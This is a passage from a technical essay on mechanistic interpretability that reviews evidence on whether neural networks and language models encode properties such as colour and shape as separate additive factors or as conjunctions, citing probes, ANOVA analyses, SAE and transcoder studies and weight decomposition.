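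If the nine vectors of a conjunctive code are perpendicular and equally long, the colour part accounts for 25% of the variation around the grand mean, the shape part for 25% and the interaction for 50%, in proportion to their dimensions. There is a colour part because the average of the three red vectors differs from the average of the three blue ones. Finding a colour part is therefore no more informative than finding red with a probe. The useful measure is the size of the interaction relative to what unrelated vectors would give, which depends on the number of factors. With five factors of ten values each, the separate parts of a conjunctive code would account for only 45 of 99,999 dimensions, or about 0.05% of the variation. If they accounted for even a modest share, that would be strong evidence of shared structure.

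*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves for three factors that shares like these always add up to 100%, as long as every combination counts equally. The same argument works for two factors. The shares add up even if the colour directions aren't perpendicular to the shape directions. "Red" and "square" could point in similar directions, for example, and the overlaps would cancel out over all nine objects. Additivity and orthogonality therefore need separate tests.

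Averages over a limited number of pictures also contain random errors. These errors spread over all eight dimensions of variation, so about half of them end up in the interaction, and a perfectly factored code can seem to have a small interaction. To correct for this, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the examples in half and compute the parts separately for each half. They measure the size of a part by the dot product of its two estimates. Errors that differ between the halves cancel on average, and a real interaction appears in both.

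Even a real interaction may be a by-product of the network's nonlinearity. In the same study, small ReLU networks learned artificial languages in which two factors contributed purely additively to the scores of possible next words. At the largest size, the median interaction was only 0.56% of the variation, but it was statistically significant in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A tiny interaction is therefore weak evidence that a network needs the combination of factors.

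### Probes tried on unseen combinations

The other main test, which comes from neuroscience, is to train a probe on some combinations and test it on others. For example, researchers could train a probe to tell red from blue using only squares and circles, then test it on triangles. The probe still works if the code is factored, but does no better than guessing if each combination of color and shape has its own neuron.

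Bernardi and colleagues use the term "cross-condition generalisation performance" for the accuracy on unseen combinations, averaged over the different ways of choosing which combinations to leave out. In their digit network, it was above chance for only two of the 35 divisions, odd against even and small against large, which were the two properties the network had learned to report.

Testing probes on unseen combinations also gave different results from ordinary probing in monkeys. Shortly after a picture appeared, an ordinary probe on neurons from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex identified which set of rules was in force about 90% of the time, but a probe tested on unseen combinations was at chance. In a neighbouring area, the anterior cingulate cortex, the ordinary probe was about 90% accurate just before the picture appeared, and the probe tested on unseen combinations was about 80%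 accurate. When the monkeys made mistakes, accuracy on unseen combinations fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three brain areas studied, while the ordinary probe's accuracy didn't change significantly.

A related measure, the parallelism score, compares the steps directly, using the cosine similarity between, for example, the step from blue to red for squares and the same step for circles. The similarity is 1 in a perfectly factored code and 0 when the nine vectors are perpendicular.

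The measures differ in how much interaction they tolerate. We can see this in the earlier three-neuron code for black and white circles and triangles, where the first neuron outputs ±1 for colour, the second ±1 for shape and the third ±e for the interaction. We calculated each measure for four values of e, with a shape readout learned from black objects and tested on white ones:

| e | Interaction's share of the variation | Similarity of the shape steps for black and white | Shape readout on white objects |
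|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | correct |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.6 | correct |
| 1 | 33% | 0 | no better than guessing |
| 1.5 | 53% | −0.38 | reversed |

At e = 0.5, the readout classifies every unseen object correctly even though the code isn't additive. Success on unseen combinations shows that the shared part outweighs the interaction, but the size of the interaction has to be measured separately. Bernardi and colleagues checked for interaction in their recordings by simulating perfectly factored codes with the same accuracy on unseen combinations. In all three brain areas, a linear readout could make more of the 35 divisions from the real activity than from any of the simulations.

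*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a reversal similar to the one in the last row. A classifier learned to tell left from right on a screen from neural activity related to a person's own position. It was 73% accurate for the position of prey the person had chosen to pursue, but only 32% accurate for the prey not chosen, where guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes the below-chance result to a code in which the direction for left and right is inverted. Accuracy far below chance is thus evidence of a consistent relation between the codes, although a readout can't use that relation without information about when to flip its answer.

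A probe for one factor that transfers across the other doesn't show that the network has a factored code for both. If a network represented only colour and ignored shape, a colour probe would transfer perfectly to new shapes, so researchers need to test each factor in turn. A probe for a conjunction can also transfer across a further factor. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a readout for an exclusive-or combination transferred almost perfectly between sets of stimuli, even early in learning. The neurons reused a code for the combination across the sets.

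### A transformer with five hidden factors

In these examples the researcher knows the factors and can label every input. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, would factor data that never showed the factors separately.

The training data come from five random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes emit one of three symbols, and the other two emit one of four. A single token stands for all five symbols, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer receives only the token's number and learns to predict the next token. The numbering doesn't indicate which symbol each process emitted, or even that there are five processes.

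Each process has a hidden state that influences its next symbols. To predict well, the transformer has to track what the sequence so far implies about every hidden state. For one process this takes three numbers with one constraint, such as three probabilities that add up to 1, so they vary in two dimensions. A factored code tracks the five processes separately and uses 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint code tracks every combination of the five hidden states with 3⁵ = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions.

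The joint code is the counterpart of a conjunctive code when the network is uncertain about its input. For a blurry coloured shape, a factored code could hold three probabilities for colour and three for shape, which together vary in four dimensions. A joint code would hold a probability for each of the nine combinations, which vary in eight dimensions. The four extra dimensions are the interaction dimensions of the ANOVA. They are redundant when colour and shape are independent, because the probability of a red square is then the probability of red times the probability of square.

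The researchers measured how many dimensions explain 95% of the variation in the final layer's activations. The factored code needs 10 and the joint code needs 135. An untrained transformer needed about 100. During training the number fell below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11.

The main transformer's layers were only 120 neurons wide, too narrow for the full joint code, so its factored code is unsurprising. But transformers 480 neurons wide also settled close to the factored prediction. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference. Neither did linking the processes in a chain, with each influenced by the symbols of those before it, as long as the tokens still let the transformer track every process separately without losing information.

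A low number of dimensions doesn't show that each process has its own directions. Shai and colleagues point out that a linear regression could recover the state of every process from the activations even if the directions overlapped. They therefore used a "vary-one" analysis. They generated sequences in which only one process varied and the symbols of the other four stayed the same, subtracted the average activation vector, and repeated this for many settings of the other four. Combining the results gave the directions that the process affects. If its effect depended on what the other processes were doing, different settings would produce different directions and the number of dimensions would grow.

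The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for the pooled data. These numbers would be equal if the processes used perpendicular sets of directions, so the sets overlapped a little. The overlap between pairs of processes fell sharply during training, though only for the two main directions of each. Most of the excess over the predicted ten dimensions came from the two processes with four symbols, which needed up to four dimensions each.

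The transformer's embedding matrix may explain part of that excess. This matrix, which turns each token into a vector before the first layer, had about 12 significant dimensions after training. An additive code for the symbols needs two dimensions for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four, or 12 in total. The transformer had learned to represent each of its 432 tokens as a sum of five parts, much as a factored code represents a red square.

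### Factoring when it costs accuracy

In this experiment, factoring saves dimensions without making predictions worse. To test a case where it does make them worse, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which. A surprising symbol from one process then suggests that the whole token may be random, in which case the token carries no information about the other four processes either. The correct inference about one process now depends on the others, so a factored code loses information.

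At replacement rates from 0.1% to 50%, the transformers reached about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later. At rates up to 5%, the final result differed little from training without noise. At 10% and above, the transformers used more and more dimensions, which improved their predictions, but the spread of variation still looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

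Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, whether or not it is the best solution. We would also expect the early stage if training picks up the strongest patterns first, since the separate processes provide most of the predictable information and the links between them provide corrections. Either explanation would make factored codes common early in training, but they would lead us to expect different results in cases the experiment didn't test, where a combination matters more than its parts.

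Older kinds of network gave similar but less clear results. A simple recurrent network with 32 neurons per layer needed 10 dimensions, while one with 64 needed about 16. An LSTM, a more elaborate type, spread its activity over more dimensions even with 32 neurons per layer.

Counting the dimensions needed for 95% of the variation can also miss interactions that fall in the remaining 5%. In the three-neuron code for black and white shapes, an interaction of e = 0.3 makes up only 4.3% of the variation, so the count would be two, the same as for a perfectly factored code. Without noise, however, a linear readout could still use the third neuron to separate black circles and white triangles from the other two combinations. A count of 11 dimensions therefore rules out a full joint code but not a few weak conjunctions.

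The data were also unusually favourable to factoring. The five processes were independent by design, and training could include all 432 combinations of symbols. In Uselis, Dittadi and Oh's 2025 study, image networks became close to additive only once training covered most of the possible combinations. Real text includes a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of its properties, many of which depend on one another.

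### What reliable generalisation requires

Shai's team began with the data and predicted the code. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh began with what a network can do. They consider a fixed network whose activation vectors feed into linear readouts, one for each factor, which researchers train on a subset of the combinations. They set out three requirements for generalising to the rest:

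- Divisibility: the readouts are able to give every combination of answers.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted subset classify all the combinations correctly.
- Stability: training on a different permitted subset leaves the predicted probabilities the same for every input.

Their theorem covers k factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. The permitted subsets can be either all subsets with just over half of the combinations, or all subsets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. If the three requirements hold, the activation vectors must be additive, and the step between the two values of one factor must be perpendicular to the step for every other factor. Under the same conditions, an additive code with perpendicular steps is also sufficient for this kind of generalisation.

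The proof uses the known result that this type of training moves a readout towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Stability forces every training example to lie exactly at the edge of the margin, so changing an object's colour leaves the score for its shape unchanged. The colour step must therefore be perpendicular to the weights of the shape readout. Those weights point along the step from one shape to the other, so the colour step is also perpendicular to the shape step.

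This argument relies heavily on stability. With two factors, the permitted subsets are any three of the four combinations. We calculated the widest-margin readouts for the three-neuron code with e = 0.5. Whichever three objects we train on, the readouts for colour and shape also classify the fourth correctly, so the code satisfies transferability despite its interaction term. It fails on stability because the fourth object lies only a third as far from the boundary as the training objects, and the choice of subset determines which object that is. A network can therefore generalise to new combinations without an additive code if we only require correct answers. The theorem applies to a stricter ideal, in which the network is also equally confident about familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

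The researchers acknowledge that stability is an idealisation that may hold only approximately. They also note that their theory keeps the network fixed and retrains the readouts on different subsets, whereas developers normally train a network once on a single dataset.

Another result is that if linear readouts can identify the values of k factors in every combination, the activation vectors need at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has. A factored code in which every value has an independent vector uses more, k(n − 1) + 1 for n values per factor. Fewer can be enough because the values of one factor can lie along a line or a curve, as small, medium and large might. In the team's simulations, one common loss function came close to the minimum and another needed about twice as many dimensions. The minimum rises to k(n − 1) + 1 if each readout can produce only two scores,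 one for the right value and one for all the wrong ones.

### Additive structure in image models

The same paper surveys how close existing image models come to this ideal. It covers CLIP and SigLIP models, which learned to match images with captions, and DINO models, which learned from images alone. The main datasets contain images with known combinations of properties. For example, dSprites has simple figures that vary in shape, colour, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

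The team found the vector for each value by averaging the activation vectors of all images with that value, as in the ANOVA. They then measured how much of the variation the sums of these vectors explained. Before this measurement, they kept only the directions that linear probes for the known properties use, and rescaled them so that a few directions with large variation couldn't dominate the result.

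The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. On each dataset, every trained model was above the baseline. This leaves 40% to 60% of the variation unexplained. Unlabelled properties of the images could account for some of it, although restricting the analysis to the probes' directions should remove much of their effect. The rest is interaction, so by this measure the models are well short of a purely factored code.

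The results for orthogonality were closer to the ideal. Directions for the same factor had a similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, while directions for different factors had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12. The average for different factors was 0.32 in an untrained network of the same kind, so training seems to move the factors apart.

The team trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. On all three datasets in this comparison, accuracy on the new combinations tended to be higher in models with more additive codes, where the sums explained more of the variation. The pattern persisted when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%. The theorem predicts such a relationship, but the correlation doesn't establish that additivity causes better generalisation. More data or better training could improve both without one causing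 the other.

### Words and their roles in language models

Such measurements are newer and less common for large language models. Several studies examine embeddings, the single vectors that summarise a word or text. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) found that sums of concept vectors could often reconstruct sentence embeddings, including those from GPT and Llama models, and could predict embeddings for new combinations of attributes. Some sentences consistently failed the test across models. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to describe how models represent compound words. Linear regression worked best, and embeddings from Mistral, OpenAI and Google were much more compositional than those from BERT, an older Google model.

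Houghton and colleagues applied the ANOVA directly to the layers of six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The two factors were the word and its part of speech, using 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". If the 156 combinations had unrelated vectors of equal length, the word would account for 49.7% of the variation between the mean vectors, the part of speech for 0.6% and the interaction for 49.7%. By the deepest layer, the actual shares were 66% to 85% for the word, 4% to 8% for the part of speech and 10% to 24% for the interaction.

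These codes are far from conjunctive by that standard, but the interaction isn't negligible. Since the interaction was larger than the part-of-speech share, less than half of the squared change between a word's noun and verb vectors was common to all the words. One likely reason is that the two uses can differ in meaning as well as grammar. A "watch" on a wrist has little to do with watching a film, so a single noun-to-verb step can't capture both the change in grammar and the change in meaning.

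A second comparison used 49 nouns as subjects and objects. The interaction was smaller, at 5% to 9%, about the same as the share for grammatical role. In both comparisons, the interaction was below 1% before the first layer, where the vectors contain almost no information about context. The models therefore build the interaction as they process the sentence.

The researchers then removed the word part and the shared noun-verb direction from each vector and trained a separate probe for each word on what was left. In the largest model, these probes distinguished noun from verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The interaction therefore contains information about part of speech that depends on the word and would not be detected by measuring only the shared direction.

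### When the chosen factors are the wrong ones

All of these tests depend on the factors that the researcher chooses. Suppose a network represents the black and white circles and triangles with one neuron for colour and another that distinguishes black circles and white triangles from the other two combinations. An analysis by colour and shape would find no shape part and a large interaction. But if we describe the same four objects by colour and by which of the two pairs they belong to, the code is additive. A large interaction can therefore mean that the network uses different factors from the researcher's, rather than that it stores each combination separately.

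Arora and colleagues found a case like this in language models. Their prompts describe a conference that runs from January 13 to March 13, the same length of time as from May 13 to some other date. The model has to subtract the first month from the second and add the difference to the third. They varied the three months independently, giving 12³ = 1,728 prompts, and split the activations at the last token into parts for each month, each pair of months and all three together.

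The interaction between the first two months depended strongly on the difference between them, so January and March had much the same interaction term as February and April. A conjunctive code would give every pair of months its own unrelated vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, the interaction among all three months had no such pattern at first, but around layers 17 and 18 it became organised by the month that answers the question. The other models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, went through similar stages.

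If we take the individual months as factors, the time difference between them is an interaction, but it behaves like a factor itself. The model still performed well when the interaction term for two months was replaced with the one for the corresponding hours on a clock, so it had a reusable code for the size of the gap, regardless of what the gap was between.

Not every organised interaction reflects a calculation the model needs. The interactions between the third month and each of the first two also depended on the difference between the months, but removing them barely affected the answers. Control prompts suggested that this kind of pattern can arise just because both months appear in the same text. By contrast, the interaction among all three months was no longer organised by the answer when the prompt contained the same months but no problem to solve.

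The full ANOVA requires every combination of the chosen factors, so the number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of factors. With five months instead of three, it would rise from 1,728 to 248,832. In practice, researchers can run the full ANOVA on only a few factors at a time, and they have to guess which ones the model might use.

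## Tests on what later layers read

Tests on activation vectors can't show whether later layers use colour and shape separately or only in particular combinations, so researchers also have to examine what the rest of the network does with those vectors.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In the 2025 Apollo post, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations explain the statistical pattern of the vectors at one layer, for example by giving them the shortest description in bits. Features of the model are the ones the model uses in its computations. To find these, they suggest drawing the whole model as a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another, then choosing the features that make the graph simplest.

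Their example has two colours and two shapes. We can put colour on the x-axis, with red at 1 and blue at −1, and shape on the y-axis, with square at 1 and circle at −1. A red square is then the point (1, 1) and a blue circle is (−1, −1). Suppose the next layer of one network has the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), which detect red and square, while the next layer of another has the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1), which detects only red squares. The four points are the same in both networks, so a method that uses only those points can't tell the networks apart.

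A better measure of sparsity wouldn't help, because a network need not use the sparsest description of its activations.

The simplest graph also depends on the next layer. For three colours and three shapes, we can count the edges:

| What the next layer detects | Edges from six factor nodes | Edges from nine conjunction nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Each colour and each shape | 6 | 18 |
| Each combination | 18 | 9 |

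The post also gives an example that doesn't involve combinations. Ten neurons together approximate the function x², and the output reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. The activations don't show which direction it is, because that information is in the output weights. A reader who tried the example recovered the direction from gradients, which measure how the output changes with each neuron's activation.

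### Three objections

One commenter objected that a researcher could notice the product structure of colours and shapes without looking at later layers. The tests in the previous section do this. The Apollo researchers agreed, but replied that the structure might be present without the model using it. The two networks above support their reply. Additive activations rule out nine unrelated vectors, but the additivity may come from the input, since a layer that passes on separate colour and shape signals has an additive code whatever later layers do with it.

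Another commenter argued that the choice between the dictionaries is mostly a matter of convenience. The commenter reasoned that every red object is either a square or a circle, so the attributions of "red square" and "red circle" (how much each latent contributes to some later quantity), taken together, should give the same answer as the attribution of "red".

A researcher can recover the effect of red on a later neuron by averaging over conjunction latents, but only by weighting the shapes equally, having a latent for each shape and knowing which latents belong together. Suppose the neuron receives 2 from red, 1 from square and −1 from circle. The "red square" latent then contributes 3 and the "red circle" latent contributes 1. Their average is 2, the correct value for red. But if 90% of red objects are squares, the average over red objects is 2.8, because it includes part of the effect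 of squareness.

The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly. Every feature is some combination of neurons, but the task is to find the right combinations. The commenter replied that a "red square" feature at least lets a person see which concepts the model represents, which a list of neuron outputs doesn't. That is enough to check whether the model has detected a red square, but not to change the colour alone or predict the response to a new combination.

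A third suggestion was to change a supposed feature inside the network and check the effect on the output. The post itself recommends using more information about the model's computations, and its authors accepted that their argument was not conclusive.

### Changing the colour and keeping the shape

A researcher can take the activation vector for a red square, replace its red part with the blue part, and let the network finish its computation. If colour is a separate factor, every later effect should match those of a blue square. In the notation of the ANOVA, the edited vector is

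x(red, square) − u(red) + u(blue) = x(blue, square) + g(red, square) − g(blue, square)

In a perfectly factored code, the interaction terms g are zero, so the edited vector is exactly the vector for a blue square. The swap then succeeds whatever the later layers read, so it can't distinguish our two networks. The swap is more informative when the interaction terms aren't zero, because the edited vector keeps the red square's interaction term. If later layers rely on that term, the output will differ from the output for a real blue square.

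To find out whether later layers combine the factors, we can apply the ANOVA idea to a later neuron's response R:

R(red, square) − R(red, circle) − R(blue, square) + R(blue, circle)

This is 0 for the neuron that detects red and 1 for the neuron that detects red squares. If the earlier code is additive, a nonzero result means the network computes the combination between the two layers.

The weights can show how it does so. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from red, 1 from square and nothing from the other values. Its response is additive if its threshold is 0, but it responds only to red squares if its threshold is 1. To tell whether a neuron detects a combination, researchers therefore need to know its threshold as well as the directions it reads. Inspecting single neurons can also miss a combination that the network computes with many neurons at once, as in the circuits of Hänni and colleagues.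 Since some combinations are only by-products, researchers should trace a combination's effect through to the output.

Commenters on the Apollo post raised two further difficulties with interventions. First, the best direction for detecting a feature may not be the best one for changing it. If the colour and shape directions have a similarity of 0.5, adding one unit of the colour direction also moves the activation half a unit along the shape direction. To change colour alone, we have to move the activation at right angles to the shape direction. Second, a direction close to the true one would have much the same effects, so a successful intervention doesn't show that a researcher has found the exact feature.

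### Adding up the effects of latents

In ordinary text, researchers can't vary every factor separately, but they can remove latents. If later layers read colour and shape separately, the effect of removing both equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. But with a neuron for red squares, removing colour from the red square (1, 1) gives (0, 1), and the neuron falls from 1 to 0. Removing shape alone or removing both has the same effect, so the single effects add up to 2 while the joint effect is 1.

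Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this for SAE latents in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 latents with the largest activations and removed the contributions of some of them from the activation vector. They left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model and measured a behaviour, such as how strongly the model favoured the verb form that agrees with the subject.

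Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets. The researchers sampled 384 subsets for each prompt, used 256 to estimate the effect of each latent, and tested the estimates on the other 128. They measured the share of the variation in behaviour that the sum of the latents' individual effects does not explain, which is zero if the effects add up.

They tested six behaviours in each of three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Single effects explained most of the variation in these 18 settings, with the median unexplained share ranging from 1.5% to 8.2%. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

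As a control, the team rotated the 16 contributions into random mixtures that covered the same directions and had the same total. The unexplained share was lower for the SAE's latents than for the mixtures in every setting. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, it was 2.2% with the latents and 12.0% with the mixtures. For a number-comparison task in the same model, the two shares were nearly equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%.

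The later layers therefore respond more simply to the SAE's latents than to arbitrary mixtures of them. But the test doesn't compare factors with conjunctions. If a dictionary has a "red square" latent, removing it takes away both colour and shape, so the test can't measure any interaction between them. In the extreme case where each input activates only one latent, there are no joint effects to measure and the result would be perfectly additive.

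How additive the effects are also depends on the size of the change. Halving the removed contributions made the effects more additive in eight of the nine settings where Ma and colleagues tried it. We would expect this, since a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. Effects also tended to be more additive in later layers, where less computation remains. Random mixtures showed much the same trend.

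Steering, in which researchers add directions to push a model towards some behaviour, was much less additive. The team applied 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise effects reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.5874 to 0.7790. The directions went into different layers, so an early change could alter the activations that a later one acted on.

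### Opposites in three languages

Swapping whole groups of latents gives more specific evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each latent reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and later ones. Together, the 30 million latents approximate the model's MLP layers, which process each token's activations with ordinary neurons. The team used the latents to graph how the model reached an answer, then tested the graph by changing activations in the original model.

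One set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The prompts involve three factors: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language. The team tried to change each separately.

- To change the operation, they suppressed the latents for opposites and activated latents for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
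- To change the word, they replaced latents for the size meaning of "small" with latents for the temperature meaning of "hot", again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- To change the language, they replaced the latents that detect it in early layers. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

These swaps are better evidence for factors than a successful probe is, because parts taken from one combination worked in others. If the model had an unrelated feature for "opposite of small in French", synonym latents from an English prompt should not have produced a French synonym.

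The evidence has limits. The synonym latents changed the answer only at about four times their normal strength, and the team used six times. Of the 27 latents in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The operation also seems to affect the answer partly through attention, which moves information between token positions and which the method treats as fixed.

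Near the output, the transcoder has latents for particular words in particular languages, such as "large" in Chinese. These may be real conjunction features of the model, or the transcoder may have introduced the combinations, because a model can choose the right word without a conjunctive code. Suppose the right word is the French "grand", and each word's score gains one point for the right meaning and one for the right language. Then "grand" gets two points, while the English "large" and the French "petit" get one each.

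### Adding 36 and 59

Addition does require a combination, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has to combine 6 and 9 to work out the last digit of 36 + 59. A linear readout of a factored code can't detect sums ending in 5, because it would have to accept 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 but reject 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. This is the same problem as with the black circles and white triangles. The network needs a nonlinear step that depends on both digits.

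Lindsey and colleagues found latents that seem to perform this step. They recorded each latent's activation on 10,000 addition problems, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. One latent responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes latents for a sum ending in 5. In parallel, other latents combine approximate sizes, such as a number near 36 with one near 60, and promote a sum near 92. Together, these latents lead the model to answer 95 for 36 + 59.

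The latent for 6 and 9 is a conjunction latent, but the model seems to reuse it widely across calculations. It responds in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts an end time from a starting minute and a typical duration. It also responds in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the year before the first volume was 1959, so predicting the date involves adding 36 to 1959. When the team replaced the latent with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

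Other models seem to add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a related mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model places each number on several circles, which represent its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. It then adds the remainders on each circle separately. The same mechanism handles questions about months and days of the week.

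The circles don't avoid the need for an interaction. If two numbers correspond to angles a and b, their sum has the coordinate

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and no sum of a part for a and a part for b can equal these products. But the interaction has a simple structure. On the circle for last digits, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 end at the same point, whereas a lookup table needs separate entries for them. Such a table has 55 entries if the order of the digits doesn't matter.

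The two accounts concern different models, so both may be right. But a sparse dictionary could also make circles look like a lookup table. The Apollo post describes how an SAE can cover a smooth curve with hundreds of latents, each for a short segment, even if the model doesn't divide the curve that way. The *Polymer* swap doesn't show whether the model uses a table or a circle, because it could be replacing a table entry or moving the activation from 5 to 8 on a circle.

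A more informative test would be to remove the direction that the latent for 6 and 9 detects and see whether the model also gets worse at 7 + 8. The evidence for the circles is also incomplete, because Goodfire had to enlarge them to many times their natural size to steer the answers.

### Factors and combinations at once

Bushnaq has suggested that a network could use both factors and combinations at a given layer, rather than only one of them, as we have assumed so far. He imagines a model with directions for a thousand animals, all within a 50-dimensional space that has a direction for each of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits (groups of weights that perform a particular computation) read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the "furry" direction to predict an allergic reaction, or the "size" direction, which applies to houses as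 well as animals.

The activation vector for an elephant can be written as the elephant direction or as a sum of attributes:

x = Σ (animal strength × animal direction) = Σ (attribute strength × attribute direction)

A dictionary with both animal and attribute latents at full strength would produce 2x instead of x. Halving the strengths corrects the sum but gives every latent the wrong value, so a circuit that reads "elephant" would seem to receive half its input from the elephant latent and half from the 50 attribute latents. Circuits for attributes look complicated if the dictionary has only animal latents, and vice versa. No single dictionary has latents whose activations match all the values that the circuits use.

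The same problem can occur with coloured shapes. If one later neuron detects red and another detects red squares, the graph needs a "red" node for the first and would be simpler with a "red square" node for the second. But the activation vector contains the red part only once.

One commenter objected that the animals in this example are just common sets of attributes. The model couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes, so the commenter argued that a true "elephant" feature should have its own direction. Bushnaq accepted that the model couldn't represent an elephant without any attributes, but replied that the elephant direction still matters because circuits read it. He said that describing those circuits only through attributes would be as unhelpful as describing them through neurons.

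The objection doesn't remove the problem, because whether a direction can vary independently doesn't determine whether later layers read it. It does show that the example depends on animals having fairly stable attributes. Bushnaq guessed that such cases would be common in language models because these models contain so many circuits.

### Decomposing the computation

As a remedy, Bushnaq proposes identifying the circuits first and then finding the directions they read and write. Several newer methods move toward this by including more of the network's computation.

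A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, instead of rebuilding a single activation vector. This helps if the layer separates the factors. If the layer's output depends on colour but not shape, red squares and red circles produce the same output, so one "red" latent can handle both. But if the layer passes on both colour and shape, a "red square" latent still replaces two latents with one. A crosscoder, which reconstructs several layers from one set of latents, has the same weakness if colour and shape persist across those layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed with a commenter that the standard versions of both methods share this problem with SAEs.

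Results for transcoders are mixed. Shi and colleagues report that one study found them at least as good as SAEs in GPT-2 Small and two other small models, while another found them worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. In an 18-layer model, crosscoders reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. These comparisons measure how well the methods reconstruct activations or preserve the model's behaviour, and they don't test for factors.

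Some transcoder latents may add little to a list of neurons, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of them closely match single neurons. But in one case, where the model predicts the word "red", two latents each combined a few neurons to pick out an interpretable part of one neuron's mixed activity. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, proposed replacing individual latents with linear transformations, so that one unit could treat many inputs in the same way without a separate latent for each.

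Weight decomposition goes further. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each of the network's weight matrices into a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours decompositions that need few pieces for each input. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

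This requirement works against conjunctions. Suppose that every coloured shape needs only a piece of its own and that both factors affect the output. The "red square" piece must then read zero from the other eight objects, or leaving it in place would change their outputs. But in a factored code,

x(red, square) = x(red, circle) + x(blue, square) − x(blue, circle)

so a direction that reads zero from the three objects on the right also reads zero from the red square. The nine separate pieces can't exist.

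In smaller examples, weight decomposition can more easily miss the separate colour and shape axes. When two colours lie at opposite ends of one axis and two shapes at opposite ends of another, one piece can read the diagonal through red square and blue circle, and another can read the diagonal through red circle and blue square. If colour and shape have equal strengths, we calculate that each object needs only one of these diagonal pieces, compared with two when colour and shape are read separately. Weight decomposition could therefore still choose the diagonals in Chughtai and Bushnaq's example.

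Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they increased the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in their main decomposition, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. Both kinds of transcoder used nearly all their available latents, and further checks suggested that the extra ones came from splitting. This is encouraging if the goal is to avoid combinations that the model doesn't use, although the model's true features are unknown.

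The decomposition is still imperfect. Removing unneeded pieces at random raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model reached after about 27% of its training. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging removals, the output changed moderately after 20 search steps and severely after 160. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that this adversarial search seemed important for finding the pieces that matter to an output, which casts some doubt on circuits found with weaker tests.

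The method also takes a lot of compute for large models. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce this by decomposing only the weights that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. Researchers could choose prompts that vary two factors in every combination, then check whether the recovered pieces read each factor separately.

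## Training dictionaries to recover the factors

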